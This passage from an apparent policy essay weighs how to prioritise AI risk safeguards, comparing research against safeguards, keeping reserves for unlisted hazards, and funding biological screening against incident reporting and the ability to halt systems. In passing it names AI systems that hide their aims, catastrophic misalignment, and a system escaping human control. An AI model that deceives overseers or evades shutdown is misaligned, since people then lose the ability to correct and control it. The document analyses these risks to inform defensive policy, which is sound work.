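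The size of a risk still limits how much harm a safeguard can prevent, since none can remove more than 20 units from B. But a ranking like the Delphi experts' is only the first step towards a budget, which also requires knowing what each safeguard would cost, how much harm it would prevent and who already funds it.

### When better information is worth more than another safeguard

Research can improve the ranking, but the money could pay for safeguards instead. In the coin-toss example, learning for certain which hazard is larger would reduce the harm from 30 units a year to 22.4. Without that knowledge, a fifth unit of effort, again split evenly, would reduce the harm slightly more, to 21.2.

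Knowledge can last longer, though. Suppose the safeguards need four units every year and the research takes one of those units in the first year only. People would suffer 31.6 units of harm in the first year, 1.6 more than with no research, but 7.6 fewer in each later year.

Information is much more valuable if safeguards need at least three units of effort to work. In that case, knowing which hazard is larger reduces the average harm by 37.5, from 63.75 to 26.25, while a fifth unit of effort reduces it by less than 2. Research that raises people's confidence only from 50 to 80 per cent still reduces it by 22.5. Information is most valuable when people have to make an all-or-nothing choice and are unsure which way to go, and it doesn't help if they would do the same whatever it showed.

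Research also has to be able to answer the question. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet. They think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, so research could show whether the danger is real for the kinds of system people are building. If they are right, people on both sides of the dispute have a reason to fund that research.

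*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes postponing work on some risks until more is known about the abilities that would cause them. Early safeguards rest on little evidence and may do more harm than good, and later evidence may show that none are needed. But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if AI progresses extremely fast and systems often hide their aims, people who wait until loss of control is a clear danger may not have time to prepare.

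People who demand too much evidence before acting may also never collect it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls for "evidence-based" policy helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. This is a good aim for a government that can't decide which risk is worst, provided the companies under study don't control the results. Companies did control the results on leaded petrol, and people waited forty years for independent evidence.

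### A reserve for hazards not yet listed

Every ranking leaves out the hazards that nobody has thought of. People can still prepare for these hazards, which Kaplan and Garrick put in an "other" row, by keeping some effort uncommitted and using it when a new hazard appears.

In the worked example, if people know the sizes of A and B but hold back one of their four units of effort, the harm rises from 22.4 to 31.6, or by about 9.3. Suppose that the spare unit would halve the harm from a new hazard if people noticed it in time. Holding it back is then worthwhile if they expect at least 18.5 units of harm a year from unlisted hazards, which is equivalent to an 18.5 per cent yearly chance of something as bad as A. That is high for an old technology such as ammonia storage but more plausible for one as new as AI, though nobody can measure it. The reserve also adds less harm if people can use it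 on A and B late in a year when no new hazard has appeared.

Uncommitted money may not be enough, because a government can't train investigators or pass a law overnight. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that the risks of such a change are profoundly uncertain. Someone who rejects the first assumption may still want a reserve, because even X-rays, which changed society less than those revolutions, had a serious hazard that few people expected.

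Reserves look like waste until people need them, and others find different uses for them. To plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, the British government diverted more than half the staff in its emergency planning unit. A reserve is probably safer if its staff have useful work in quiet years, such as investigating small incidents.

### Biological safeguards or general ones

Suppose a government can afford to expand one of two programmes. The first would test AI models for dangerous knowledge of biology and block requests for help with weapons. The second would require developers to report serious incidents and near misses, and make sure someone could halt a dangerous system.

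Ranking by expected harm gives no clear answer. The Delphi experts put weapons near the top, but beginners got only modest help from the older models tested in the 2025 laboratory trial. The effect of additional effort is easier to judge. Leading developers already filter requests about biological weapons, whereas the World Internet Conference finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In most countries, a little extra money would probably do more good if spent on reporting than on filtering.

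Price's rule supports the biological programme, because nobody can undo an epidemic. It also supports being able to halt an AI system, since people might never regain control of one that escaped. It gives less support to incident reporting, which can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller incidents come first.

Someone who follows Narayanan and Kapoor would want reporting, and would place most defenses against biological attacks outside the AI model. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. They are wary of central control over AI, but their optimism also depends on the ability to stop individual systems, since they expect companies to shut down and redesign any that behave dangerously.

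Sorting risks by urgency and consequence leads to a mix of measures. The World Internet Conference recommends testing systems for dangerous abilities before release, and keeping ways for people to take over a system, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. It also recommends prompt reporting of fast-spreading harms such as fraud.

The four rules therefore lead to fairly similar conclusions about reporting incidents, being able to halt a system and screening DNA orders, but differ more on how far to restrict the models themselves. Incident reports could also help improve the ranking. A government could reasonably begin with these three measures and argue about the rest while it collects evidence, although the similar conclusions don't show how much to spend on each.

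Some of the shared measures may achieve little if a government only partly implements them. The European Union's AI Act already requires some incident reporting, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty is so limited that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. Reports also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the warnings from Davis-Besse.

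An AI system is hard to halt once a hospital or a power grid depends on it, and a developer can't halt copies that other people have downloaded. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore recommends preparing society for the damage that an emergency shutdown would do. A hospital that has practised working without its AI system can turn it off at once, so the people in charge are more likely to order a shutdown while it can still help.
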